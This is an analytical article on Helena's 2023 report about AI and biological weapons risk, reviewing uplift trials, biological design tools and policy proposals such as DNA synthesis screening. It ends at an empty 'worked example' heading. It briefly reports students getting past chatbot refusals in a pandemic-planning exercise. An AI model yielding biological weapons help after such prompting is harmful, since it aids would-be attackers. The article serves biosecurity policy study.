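# Helena's 2023 report "Biosecurity in the Age of AI"

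## Who wrote the report and how it came about

*Biosecurity in the Age of AI* is a 2023 policy statement about the danger that artificial intelligence will help people make biological weapons. Mark Dybul, an American physician who once ran the US government's global AIDS programme, wrote it as chair of a meeting of biosecurity and AI experts. Helena, a private organisation in Los Angeles, held the meeting at the Rockefeller Foundation's Bellagio Center in Italy. Dybul argues that AI could put such weapons within reach of more people and make the worst of them more harmful. He makes six groups of recommendations for governments, AI and biotechnology developers, and research funders.

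The month in which the statement appeared is less certain than the year. Helena's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2024), a project page with the same title as the statement, dates the start of the preparatory work to January 2023 but gives no month for the statement. The preparation included a six-month review, so if the review was finished before Dybul wrote, the statement dates from the middle of the year at the earliest. Helena also lists President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 among the documents that the statement and the discussions around it influenced. If that is right, the statement probably appeared between about July and October.

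The statement covers two kinds of AI. A large language model (LLM) is trained mainly on text and answers questions, and newer ones also carry out tasks. A biological design tool (BDT) is trained on biological data and helps design proteins or other biological agents. The usual worry about LLMs is that they help people with little training, whereas BDTs mostly extend what skilled people can do. Dybul calls the combination of AI and biotechnology "AI bioconvergence".

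### Helena

Henry Elkus and Zachary Bohn founded Helena in 2015. Helena's *First Principles* describes the organisation's purpose as finding possible solutions to societal problems and then putting them into practice, one project at a time. Helena has two legal arms. Helena Group Foundation, a US charity, runs the non-profit projects. Helena Special Investments, a privately owned company, invests in or starts businesses where it sees both a social benefit and an attractive return.

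Helena classes its biosecurity work as non-profit, and the foundation reported no revenue from it in 2023. However, the foundation's tax return for that year, reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *Helena Group Foundation*, shows that its chair, Elkus, and its treasurer, Sam Feinburg, were in business together in Helena's investment company. Three of the foundation's five voting directors were independent.

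According to its *Converting ideas into reality*, Helena chooses projects by asking whether a solution works and whether Helena can carry it out in a constructive and unique way. It also considers expected impact, feasibility and relevance to the problems of the next 50 years. A great many projects could meet these criteria, so the choice depends a lot on whom Helena talks to.

Helena mostly talks to its members. Its *A group of remarkable people focused on implementing solutions to societal challenges* lists members including four-star generals, Fortune 100 executives, Nobel laureates, AI experts, Academy Award winners and Olympic athletes. Nobody can apply to join or buy a place. Members suggest projects, and some lead, fund or advise on the ones Helena takes up.

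The foundation is small. In 2023 it had six employees, took in $707,151 and spent $1,616,110. The biosecurity project cost $375,826, a little under a quarter of that spending. The only project that cost more was America in One Room ($655,348), which brings a representative sample of American voters together for several days to deliberate on policy. Helena usually works by bringing people together to talk, and it did the same with experts at the Bellagio meeting.

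In the same return, the foundation says the biosecurity project's purpose is to "advance wise policy" on synthetic biology by supplying policymakers with research, proposals and advice. Helena was therefore looking for things to recommend from the outset. The names of the foundation's donors are withheld from the public copy of the return, so it doesn't show who paid for the work.

### Mark Dybul

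Dybul has spent his career working in infectious disease and running very large health programmes. Georgetown University's profile *Mark Dybul* lists a research fellowship on HIV under Anthony Fauci at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases in the late 1990s. According to a second Georgetown profile, he also worked at the institute on the first randomised controlled trial of combination HIV therapy in Africa.

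Dybul then helped design PEPFAR, the US President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, and led it from 2006 to early 2009 as US Global AIDS Coordinator, with the rank of ambassador. In November 2012 the Global Fund (2012), an international body that finances the fight against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, appointed Dybul its executive director. Dybul held that post until 2017. Dybul is also a professor of medicine at Georgetown and co-directs its Center for Global Health Practice and Impact.

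None of these posts was in AI or biological weapons policy. That matters less for a chair than for a sole author, since a chair's job is to listen to specialists and turn their advice into something a government could act on, and Dybul had spent years in government working with such advice. Simprints' *Mark Dybul*, a profile from a non-profit that makes biometric identification technology, lists Dybul as chief executive of Renovaro Biosciences from 2021 to October 2024. Dybul was therefore running a biotechnology company in 2023, when the statement addressed recommendations to biotechnology developers.

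Dybul is also a Helena member. Helena says its members neither pay nor earn fees for their participation, but the foundation paid Dybul $145,502 for "consulting services" in 2023, making Dybul one of its two highest-paid contractors that year. It paid another $107,000 in 2024, according to the tax returns reproduced by Civic Intelligence. Neither return gives the purpose of the consulting, which may have covered the statement, other biosecurity work or something else. A fee for a defined piece of work would not necessarily break the membership rule, and policy organisations commonly pay the people who write their reports. Still, readers who know Dybul only as a Helena member who chaired a meeting would not expect payments of this size.

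### The dispute over DEEP VZN

Helena traces its commitment to biosecurity to an argument about searching wildlife for unknown viruses. In October 2021 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) launched a $125 million programme called DEEP VZN, short for Discovery & Exploration of Emerging Pathogens, Viral Zoonoses. (A zoonosis is a disease that passes from animals to people.) The programme aimed to find viruses that could cause a pandemic before they spilled over into humans. Researchers were to collect tens of thousands of samples from wildlife in Africa, Asia and Latin America, characterise up to 12,000 previously unknown viruses, and make their genetic sequences public.

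Helena learned of the programme in 2022 and thought it dangerous, though well meant. Its objections make a convenient guide to three terms that recur in the statement:

- Biosafety is protection against the accidental release of harmful organisms. Helena feared that DEEP VZN's staff could cause such an accident while collecting samples in the field or processing them in a laboratory.
- Biosecurity is protection against deliberate misuse. Here the fear was that somebody would use the programme's findings to make a weapon.
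- Information risk comes from publishing or otherwise passing on material that people could use to cause harm. Open publication of thousands of viral genomes was, for Helena, the heart of the problem.

The third objection leads to AI. Scientists settled on open publication when few people could do anything harmful with a viral genome. If new tools reduce the skill needed, a sequence already in a public database becomes more dangerous each year. Supporters of virus discovery can reply that the early warning is worth the risk. Whether they are right depends on how much a health agency can do with a catalogue of viruses that have not yet infected anyone, and on how many people could turn an entry in that catalogue into a pathogen. Helena believed that the number of people who could do so was rising and that USAID had not examined it properly.

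Helena took its concerns to senior US officials. By its own account, it was one member of a broader coalition of scientists, biosecurity experts and policymakers, and people in the Biden White House and both parties in Congress shared its concerns. USAID ended the programme in July 2023.

According to Helena, USAID ended the programme because it had reassessed its approach to pandemic preparedness and no longer considered looking for unknown viruses before they spill over a priority for global health security. USAID could have dropped the programme as a poor use of money without agreeing with critics that it was dangerous. Helena was also a party to the dispute, and its account does not establish how much the security argument influenced USAID's decision.

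The work that led to the statement began half a year before DEEP VZN ended, so the end of DEEP VZN did not prompt it. According to the foundation's own programme descriptions, as given in Cause IQ's *Program areas at Helena Group Foundation*, Helena was developing a biosecurity and biosafety project during 2022 and made it a major project in 2023. That fits Helena's account that the campaign against DEEP VZN, rather than its outcome, drew the organisation in.

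### The 2023 review and the Bellagio meeting

In January 2023 Helena began a six-month review of biological risks, consulting nearly 100 experts from universities, government, technology, public health and the private sector. According to Helena, "a significant subset" of them pointed to growing risks at every stage from reading genetic material to manufacturing it, and to gaps in oversight that could allow accidents, misuse and harmful publication.

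Helena does not say how large the "subset" of experts was, what the remaining experts thought, or how it chose whom to ask. The review shows that a fair number of informed people were worried, but it would be a mistake to cite it as a survey in which nearly 100 experts agreed.

Helena then invited a smaller group to question the findings and test possible responses. They met for two and a half days at the Bellagio Center, the Rockefeller Foundation's conference centre on Lake Como. Helena mentions the foundation only as the owner of the venue. Preparation for the meeting included an extensive review of existing policies and the research literature.

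AI was the main subject, but the group also took up two older controversies about laboratory research:

- Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is legitimate life-science research whose results somebody could readily misuse to cause serious harm. The researchers' intentions do not come into it; what counts is what another person could do with the findings.
- An enhanced pathogen of pandemic potential (ePPP) is a pathogen able to cause a pandemic that researchers have made more transmissible or more virulent.

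Enhanced-pathogen research and dual-use research overlap, because enhancing a pathogen often yields results open to misuse, but they are not the same. A virus collected from a wild animal and only sequenced, as DEEP VZN proposed, is not an enhanced pathogen, however dangerous it is. Publishing its genome could still raise a dual-use concern, which rules that cover only enhancement would miss.

Both controversies long predate chatbots. Their place on the agenda reflects how Helena came to the subject, through a dispute about pathogen research and open data, and the statement kept those concerns alongside newer ones about LLMs and BDTs. Both the older and newer concerns involve what Helena calls the digital-to-physical frontier, because a published genome and an AI-generated design are both only information until someone turns them into biological material.

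### Who took part, and what they agreed to

Helena describes the people at Bellagio as senior leaders from industry, government, think tanks and academia. It names only Dybul and doesn't say how many people attended or how many came from each sector, so readers can't tell from its account whether the group included many AI developers or only a few.

Helena says that many of the attendees held government positions and therefore spoke under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear at a meeting but not reveal who said it or who else was there. This is a reasonable explanation for not naming serving officials, but it doesn't explain why the project page doesn't name anybody else either. Organisers of confidential meetings can disclose more. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) held a not-for-attribution meeting on AI and biotechnology in November 2023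 and published an agenda and attendee list with its report.

Helena reports that "a group of leading experts" publicly endorsed the statement and refers readers to a separate website for their names, but it does not specify how many of them had been at Bellagio. Experts could have endorsed the text without attending, and officials who attended could have disagreed with much of it, so the list of endorsers does not show who was at the meeting or how much they agreed.

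"Biosecurity in the Age of AI" is a chairperson's statement, a report issued in the name of a meeting's chair that participants inform but do not have to sign. Dybul wrote it with what Helena calls "robust input" from the attendees. Giving input at Bellagio did not commit them or their employers to any of the six groups of recommendations, and readers cannot tell which recommendations the whole group supported and which came from a single attendee or from Dybul.

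There are good reasons to accept that drawback. Officials could take part without asking their governments to approve a text, and Dybul did not have to weaken each proposal until every participant agreed to it. A signed consensus report from the same meeting would have carried more authority, but it would probably have taken longer to produce and proposed less. Dybul also identified areas that needed further thought, continued monitoring and long-term analysis.

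## How the report says AI could make biological weapons easier to build

Dybul's recommendations rest on a view of what AI is doing to biology. Helena sets out that view on its project page, and it comes down to five claims:

- More people gain access to dangerous knowledge. LLMs and cheaper laboratory tools let people without specialist training do work that once took an expert.
- The worst possible harm grows. AI helps its users make pathogens that spread more easily, kill more people or evade vaccines and treatments better than natural ones do.
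- Published data becomes riskier. Research that scientists publish for good reasons, including large biological data sets, becomes more useful to an attacker.
- Accidents become likelier. As more people gain these abilities, some of them will work unsafely, and a synthetic pathogen could escape.
- False information worsens an outbreak. People can use AI to spread falsehoods about biology, which could cause chaos during an incident and weaken trust in biotechnology.

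Helena presents these as types of risk, but doesn't develop any of them into a scenario with a particular attacker, a series of steps and some idea of how likely each step is to succeed. It comes closest in the report's opening lines, where it asks readers to imagine that anyone with a high-school education and an internet connection could manipulate "the building blocks of life". Helena thinks this world is approaching quickly, but gives no date.

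The report's main example is the price of reading a human genome, which has fallen from nearly $3 billion to a few hundred dollars. Helena adds that writing DNA has also become far cheaper, which is more relevant to building a weapon. But cost is only one obstacle, since someone who can write DNA still has to make a virus that works.

There is good reason to leave detailed scenarios out of a public document about weapons, since a convincing one might help someone build a weapon. But without them, readers can't see which steps Dybul expects AI to make easier, and AI helps much more with some steps than with others.

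### Lower barriers and a higher ceiling

In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) introduced the term "biological design tool" (BDT), which Helena also uses. Sandbrink argued that LLMs mainly lower the barriers to misuse, which fits Helena's claim about wider access, while BDTs mainly raise the ceiling of harm because experts could use them to do what nobody could do before, which fits its claim about worse weapons.

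An LLM could lower barriers by teaching a novice about a subject, including things the novice didn't know to ask about. It could also help plan the work and later troubleshoot experiments. In the longer term, Sandbrink expected LLMs to run laboratory robots and split large projects into manageable pieces. Splitting projects this way could matter a lot to a small group, because the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes both struggled to coordinate large teams in secret.

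The argument about BDTs starts from a hypothesis in evolutionary biology that natural pathogens face a trade-off between spreading easily and severely harming their hosts. A skilled designer with good enough tools might escape this trade-off. Sandbrink also worried that governments would find more predictable weapons appealing. The United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans, partly because they might have harmed friendly troops.

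The two effects could combine if an LLM can operate a biological design tool for somebody who doesn't understand it. More people could then cause the greater harm that such tools make possible. In 2023 Sandbrink described these risks as "still largely speculative" and asked for studies comparing people using AI with people using only the internet.

### The classroom exercise

Helena supports the claim about access with a single example, an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023). Students without a scientific background joined some instructors in three groups of three or four. People with graduate-level training in the sciences did not take part. Each group had one hour and one computer with access to GPT-4 and several other chatbots, and tried to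 get the chatbots to help them cause a pandemic.

By the end of the hour, the chatbots had named four potential pandemic pathogens, outlined how scientists make viruses from synthetic DNA, and suggested how someone without the skills might proceed. They refused some requests, but the students got past the refusals without much trouble.

This result is alarming for an hour's work, but it doesn't measure uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the internet and other existing tools. As Sandbrink pointed out, no group tried to find the same information using only the internet. The students could also use search engines on their own devices, and they had already heard experts discuss biological risks. Soice and colleagues describe it only as a "qualitative classroom exercise".

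Helena cautions that the chatbots' instructions could not have enabled an untrained person to engineer a pandemic pathogen, and that with more training and time the students might have got the same results without AI. Both caveats are right, and they mean the example shows rather little. Helena also overstates the result when it says the chatbot gave step-by-step instructions for lay people. Soice and colleagues report that the chatbots pointed to existing protocols and that the students had no time to ask for a walk-through.

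### The objection from laboratory skill

Even if a chatbot could tell a novice everything in the published literature, the novice would still have to do the laboratory work, and many sceptics think amateurs fail at that stage.

Harvard's Belfer Center published a policy brief in November 2023 with a title similar to that of Dybul's statement. In *Biosecurity in the Age of AI: What's the Risk?*, Egan and Rosenbach (2023) considered the MIT exercise and an early study by RAND, a US research organisation. They thought it unclear whether the LLMs of the day offered much that people couldn't find online. They also doubted that AI know-how and commercially available tools were enough to produce a weapon, because an attacker would still have to make, store and release something very dangerous without getting caught. Like Dybul, they expected more capable models to be more worrying, but they mostly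 asked for further analysis, whereas Dybul wanted governments to set up task forces immediately.

Researchers call the missing know-how tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example. Sandbrink notes that its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology and access to the relevant protocols but still failed at an important laboratory step. A chatbot probably can't pass on the muscle memory for handling a pipette, but it might well supply the small unwritten adjustments that make a protocol work, since an expert could put those into words if asked.

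Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that sceptics lump easy skills together with hard ones. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it, whereas learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They then argue that the simplest route to causing harm needs only the basic skills. The whole dispute depends on this last claim, which outsiders can hardly check because nobody should publish the supporting detail.

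Fortunately, researchers can test much of the rest by giving some novices an LLM and seeing whether they do better.

### What the trials found

The early trials tested planning on paper. In RAND's study, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with an LLM and the internet and others with the internet alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, reports no significant difference between the two groups (p = 0.64). In January 2024, OpenAI published a larger study of GPT-4 with 100 participants, half biologists with doctorates and half students. It found a small improvement that was not statistically significant.

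These tests were reasonable for the models of 2023 but are now mainly of historical interest. By 2025, Anthropic's trials gave uplift ratios of 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Claude Opus 4, according to the same comparison. Models had also started to beat specialists on written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

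In February 2026 researchers published two much more informative studies. Both used models from around mid-2025, and their results seem at first to conflict.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. The problems came from eight sets of tasks, and the longest allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. LLMs working alone often did better than novices working with them, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models.

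Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use LLMs as well, with the models' safety filters switched off. Participants had to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus, tasks that together model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Their only training was safety training and a four-hour introduction to LLMs.

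Only five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the LLM group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks. The LLM group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, p = 0.059), and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, as one would expect if novices need to see what a technique looks like.

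The trial's failure to find a difference is decent evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the LLM group to finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

The trial also doesn't show that a lack of hands-on skill held people back. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the LLM group's transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Only 12 people in the group had successfully assembled DNA. The original analysis counted 56 as having asked for the right materials, so it looked as if most had failed during the hands-on work. However, the notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method in their last attempt. Most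 of the others had gone wrong at a step done on a computer, where the LLMs frequently gave bad advice.

Counted that way, the success rate in the lab could be as high as 41% (12 of 29). That figure is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more capable. Still, bad advice is a much more temporary obstacle than poor lab technique. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, and they think trials with newer models could show more uplift.

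Laboratory robots could also reduce the need for hands-on skill. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, on three jobs that need both biology and software skills. Every agent beat the median expert on all three. In laboratory checks, a robot running scripts written by one of the models assembled DNA correctly. A would-be attacker would still need access to such a robot, but not the manual skill to assemble the DNA.

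SecureBio's staff worked on much of the more worrying research, including the MIT exercise, the computer-based trial and the reanalysis. SecureBio is devoted to preventing biological catastrophe, so it is not a disinterested party. On the other side, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the laboratory trial, although the funders had no authority over its design. The large difference between computer work and bench work appears in the numbers whichever group one trusts.

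The claim about access therefore holds for knowledge and for work on a computer. For laboratory work, the evidence suggests that models now well over a year old help modestly, and there is little evidence about current models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial by an AI developer in November 2026, but it was a small planning exercise without laboratory work, its results were not statistically significant, and it compared the company's model with another LLM rather than with the internet. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, find that models have recently improved most on difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk, which suggests that the mid-2025 results understate the problem today.

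Helena's report describes an attacker with only a high-school education, which remains the least supported version of the claim that AI could make biological weapons easier to build. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and spot bad answers. This is plausible but unproven. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier biology experience changed how much LLMs helped, although nearly all their participants had very little.

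### Design tools and the worst case

The evidence that AI could help experts build more dangerous pathogens is indirect, because a trial to test this would be unethical. It consists of what design tools can do in legitimate research.

The tools were quite limited in 2023, when Sandbrink described them as designing proteins with relatively simple, single functions. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found that AI tools could help design fairly simple biological structures, including toxins. They could not design an entirely new virus, partly because the data needed to train such a tool did not exist. Any design would still need to be physically made and tested.

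The report's point about viruses soon needed qualifying. In September 2025 King and colleagues, in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, reported that an AI model had generated complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the genomes produced working viruses in the laboratory. These viruses do not infect people and are far simpler than most that do.

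The two kinds of tool later began to merge. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design proteins, normally a job for specialised biological models, by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. Binding to a target is one of the simpler things a designed protein can do, so this is far from designing an enhanced pathogen.

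The result matters more for the distinction between LLMs and BDTs. Sandbrink had expected that LLMs might eventually outdo specialised tools at biological design. A single product that can tutor a beginner and design a protein could both lower the barriers to misuse and raise the ceiling of harm. General models may also be able to recreate specialised ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of this, because withholding a risky tool achieves little if an agent can rebuild it from the published description.

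Skilled users are already a practical concern. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which Anthropic found scientists using its chatbot Claude for risky biology. These cases show that trained people bring dual-use work to general chatbots, but not that AI made anything more dangerous.

The claim that AI could help people make pathogens worse than those found in nature looks stronger than it did in 2023, when it was almost entirely a forecast. The tools have since improved in the way Dybul feared. But there is no public evidence that anybody has used one to make such a pathogen, and designing a virus that spreads among people is much harder than designing a protein that binds to a target.

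### Published data, accidents and false information

The other three claims have had much less testing.

The argument about published data is strong in principle. Soice and colleagues thought that the chatbots of 2023 failed to give the students a workable route to a pandemic mainly because scientists had not publicly identified a virus that was both accessible and very likely to cause one. If so, a paper that credibly identified such a virus would give everybody with a chatbot the information the students lacked. Helena had the same worry about DEEP VZN. The trials give the argument some support, because they show LLMs helping novices to work with difficult biological material on a computer. However, none of them measured how much more dangerous a particular data set becomes when people have better AI, which a funder or journal editor would need to know.

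Helena plausibly argues that accidents could increase as more people attempt laboratory work, some of them careless or badly trained, but it gives no figures. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues hints that this could happen. Participants with LLMs were more likely to start tasks and got further through them, but were no more likely to complete the whole sequence. Outside a supervised laboratory, people who get halfway through a procedure on partly wrong advice are an obvious hazard. But an LLM can also explain safety precautions to somebody who would never have looked them up. Hong and colleagues did not set out to measure accidents, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

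The claim about false information could hold even if nobody built a weapon, because a natural outbreak or a rumour of one would be enough. Sandbrink agreed that LLMs could worsen misinformation and thought this could hinder the response to a biological event and efforts to establish who was responsible, but set the problem aside as less specific to biosecurity. The uplift trials have no bearing on this claim. Helena offers no evidence of how much AI would add to the falsehoods people already spread, though the claim is easy to believe after COVID-19.

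## What the report asks of governments and AI developers

Helena summarises Dybul's six groups of recommendations on its project page. Two directly concern AI. One covers safeguards on models, and the other covers controls at the point where a design becomes biological material. The remaining four cover task forces, research on enhanced pathogens, norms and duties for research funders, and preparation for outbreaks.

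### Task forces

Dybul wants public-private AI task forces set up immediately, at the highest executive level, in countries, regions and multinational bodies. Each would include biosecurity experts, have technical working groups on particular AI risks, and work regularly with other agencies and governments. The task forces are meant to address the general risk that the technology will change faster than governments can respond.

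Many of the people who know most about the models work for the companies that sell them. Helena recognises this problem and says that funding and operating structure must protect the task forces from undue influence, but it doesn't say how. A government could refuse company money, or let companies advise but not vote, and these choices would produce quite different task forces. It is also unclear whether a task force could issue orders or only make recommendations. That matters a lot because Dybul leaves most of the difficult decisions about AI to the task forces and their working groups.

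### Safeguards on AI models

Helena says governments, biotechnology developers and life-science research funders should quickly develop safeguards for LLMs and BDTs. LLM developers are missing from that list, which is odd given how much of the threat Helena attributes to LLMs. Helena later includes them in "the private sector", and hopes accountability measures will encourage that sector to act responsibly.

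Helena recommends that working groups develop ways to test models, but doesn't specify what result should stop a release. Dybul probably went a little further in his full statement. In SecureBio's comments to the US standards agency NIST, Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024) cite that statement for the idea that agencies could use test results to set thresholds for releasing models and granting access to them. They also recommend testing models with and without their safeguards. A model that is safe only with its safeguards might be acceptable on a company's own servers but not as a free download, since users could remove the safeguards from their copies.

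The amount of computation used to train a model is the easiest basis for a threshold, but a poor one. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required extra reporting from developers who used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, or 10²³ if the data was mainly biological. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, compares two protein tools against the lower limit. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins, exceeded it with 1.38 × 10²³ operations. RFDiffusion, which designs new proteins, took 2.14 × 10²⁰, less than a four-hundredth of the limit. Rivera thinks the ability to design new proteins could be more hazardous, and would set thresholds by what a tool can do. That requires good tests of what tools can do, and few exist for biological design tools.

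Dybul is most hesitant about access, asking task forces to consider "whether and how" to control it, perhaps through two kinds of rule enforced by a body with real powers. Know Your Customer rules, used in banking, require a supplier to verify who is buying. Know Your Order rules require the supplier to understand what it is selling, why the customer wants it and what could go wrong. Know Your Order suits DNA better than AI because a DNA order is a definite item. One customer may send a chatbot thousands of requests on unrelated subjects, so the company would have to keep watching how the customer used the model.

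Helena also asks working groups to consider legal liability, but does not say whether the developer, the company hosting a model or the user should be liable for any harm. It wants them to address AI-generated falsehoods about biology, but proposes no specific measure.

### Open tools or controlled access

Academics often release BDTs openly, so anyone can download the code and the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Whether they should continue is probably the most contested question that Dybul left to the task forces.

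Carter and Butchello (2026) offer a compromise in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that also works on biological threats. Their compromise relies on the difference between having a copy of a tool and using it through an API, which lets users send requests to a model on somebody else's computers. The host of an API can watch what users do and cut off their access.

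| Risk level of the tool | Who may have a full copy | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

A tool that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules would be at level 1. A tool trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data would be at level 4.

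The main argument for control is that nobody can take back an open release. The developers of Evo, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, from its training data. Rivera reports that people trained it further on such viruses shortly after its release. An API can also help honest users who lack the computers or expertise to run a tool themselves, so control doesn't always reduce the number of people who benefit.

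Rivera still concluded in September 2025 that managed access was mostly wrong for the BDTs of the time. Academic groups build many of them, and most can't afford to run an API or judge which users to trust. Users also can't adapt a tool to their own problem. Managed access also makes peer review harder. When *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 without its code, a group of researchers complained that even the reviewers couldn't examine it, and that other scientists might waste effort recreating the model. Rivera's more basic objection is that security experts haven't specified which threats the restrictions should prevent, so developers can't tell which tools to restrict.

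Checks on users can also be unfair. Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried about researchers at newer or poorer institutions, particularly in the Global South. One said some scientists might be afraid to identify themselves because their research interests could expose them to funding cuts or intimidation.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Carter and Butchello would leave the safest tools open, while Rivera expects riskier tools soon and wants US national laboratories to be ready to host them. The positions differ on what to do before anyone has properly assessed the threats. For the few tools at level 4, the case for control seems stronger, because a mistaken release, unlike a mistaken restriction, can't be undone.

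That argument doesn't apply to most BDTs. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, and checking every user of every tool would be expensive and probably achieve little. Even supporters of control haven't finished sorting the tools by risk. In early 2026, NTI's Jaime Yassif wrote that a clearly defined set of risk tiers was still to come.

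### The digital-to-physical frontier

Dybul is much firmer about DNA. Helena calls the digital-to-physical frontier "the primary safeguard against misuse". It wants governments, especially those with advanced biology and AI industries, to make DNA synthesis screening mandatory as an essential first step. Screening addresses both wider access and more harmful designs, since novices and experts would both need the DNA.

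Many protein designers agree, and in a 2024 letter covered by The Decoder they called the manufacture of synthetic DNA "a key biosecurity checkpoint". They build the design tools, so it suits them to put the burden on DNA suppliers. Rivera agrees that the checkpoint is critical, but points out that synthesis comes late in the process and no check is perfect, so there should be earlier checks too.

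A supplier that screens properly compares the ordered sequence with databases of sequences of concern, which come from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. According to Carter and Butchello, good practice for a harmless sequence is to confirm that the customer belongs to an institution. If the sequence resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, suppliers often ask for documents and a signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer.

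Some companies have screened voluntarily for years. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* recounts that they formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to develop safeguards. But NTI's *Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction* found that screening was becoming more expensive relative to suppliers' other costs. Companies that don't screen can charge less than those that do, and a legal requirement for all suppliers would remove that advantage. IFP's 2026 strategy, *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, estimates that about 80% of commercial suppliers must screen before the risk falls meaningfully, and concludes that two decades of voluntary measures haven't achieved this.

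Helena doesn't specify whether "mandatory" screening would bind every supplier or only those selling to publicly funded scientists. The US government's November 2026 policy takes the narrower approach, as NTI points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* National law also has limited reach abroad, though Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

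Benchtop synthesisers are harder to deal with because they let a laboratory make DNA itself, without an outside supplier seeing the order. Any check has to happen inside the machine or when somebody buys it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that, under the 2024 US framework, manufacturers should build in screening that runs before the machine makes anything. Dybul wanted working groups to develop tools and policies that would also cover individuals operating these machines, but left the groups to work out how. A rule about new machines would not affect those already in use.

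AI-designed sequences are also harder to detect, because screening software looks for similarity to known sequences and biological design tools can design proteins unlike any known protein. Rivera cites a study in which several popular programs missed more than 10% of the sequences of concern that AI had redesigned, although developers then updated the programs.

Helena wants governments to invest in "next generation" screening. Rivera suggests software that predicts what a sequence does. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a prototype built by Google DeepMind that watermarks AI-designed proteins. In *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, Carter and Wheeler propose a cryptographically signed record of the design process, which suppliers could use to judge a customer's intentions. Watermarks and signed records help only with designs from tools that add them.

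To find weaknesses in screening, Helena recommends three practices that it takes from cybersecurity:

- Blue-teaming is a thorough assessment of the threats to a system. A blue team might look for every stage at which a supplier could overlook a dangerous order.
- Yellow-teaming means building or updating systems to cope with the weaknesses that blue-teaming found, for example by improving the screening software.
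- Red-teaming is simulated attack. With suitable precautions, testers might place orders to find out whether suppliers notice them.

Dybul recommends the same practices for AI models. Helena doesn't say who would employ the testers or what would happen to a supplier that failed. Rivera noted that in the United States, no government body had the authority to audit suppliers and private groups had done most of the testing. Publishing the results by name would also show criminals which suppliers to buy from. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty to prevent that.

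### A worked example

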